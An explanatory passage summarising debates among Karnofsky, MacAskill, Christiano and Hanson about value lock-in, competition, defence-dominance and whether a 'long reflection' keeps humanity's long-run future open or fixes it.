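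Karnofsky describes three possible futures: governments fix whatever they like, competition produces a predictable result, or society remains truly changeable. Karnofsky argues that if this century decides between them, it would be the most important one, even if the outcome is a society that stays changeable. But a changeable society could still become fixed later. Karnofsky notes that it could choose lock-in in any year, and that a few years of policies favoring lock-in could have permanent effects. Unless something protects the society's openness, this century would only have postponed the decision.

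Karnofsky thinks this could be the most important century for humans even without lock-in, because they may stop running the world. Humanity's special influence would end at that point, but without lock-in, events that mattered just as much could continue for billions of years.

A reader commenting on Forethought's summary asks what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought each other indefinitely. Natural selection might then continue on a different timescale. The main answer in MacAskill's essay is defence-dominance, so the outcome depends largely on whether future weapons will favour defenders, which nobody knows. If attackers keep the advantage, the powers might fight until one wins, which would bring back lock-in through conquest. Change would continue for a long time only if attacks succeeded often enough to upset the balance but never gave one side complete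 victory.

A world without competition might not be stable either. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that lacked them lost wars or fell behind. Without that pressure, a society might drift at random or forget how to reason well. An institution with perfect copies of its founders could guard against this, but a peaceful world government with ordinary human leaders might not.

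Efforts to keep the long-run outcome open could also fix it. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent anyone from locking in everything else. Hanson replies that a central authority strong enough to limit competition during a long reflection could also impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under continued competition. A long reflection could therefore extend the pivotal period by centuries, or end it early by creating an authority that locks in its own values.
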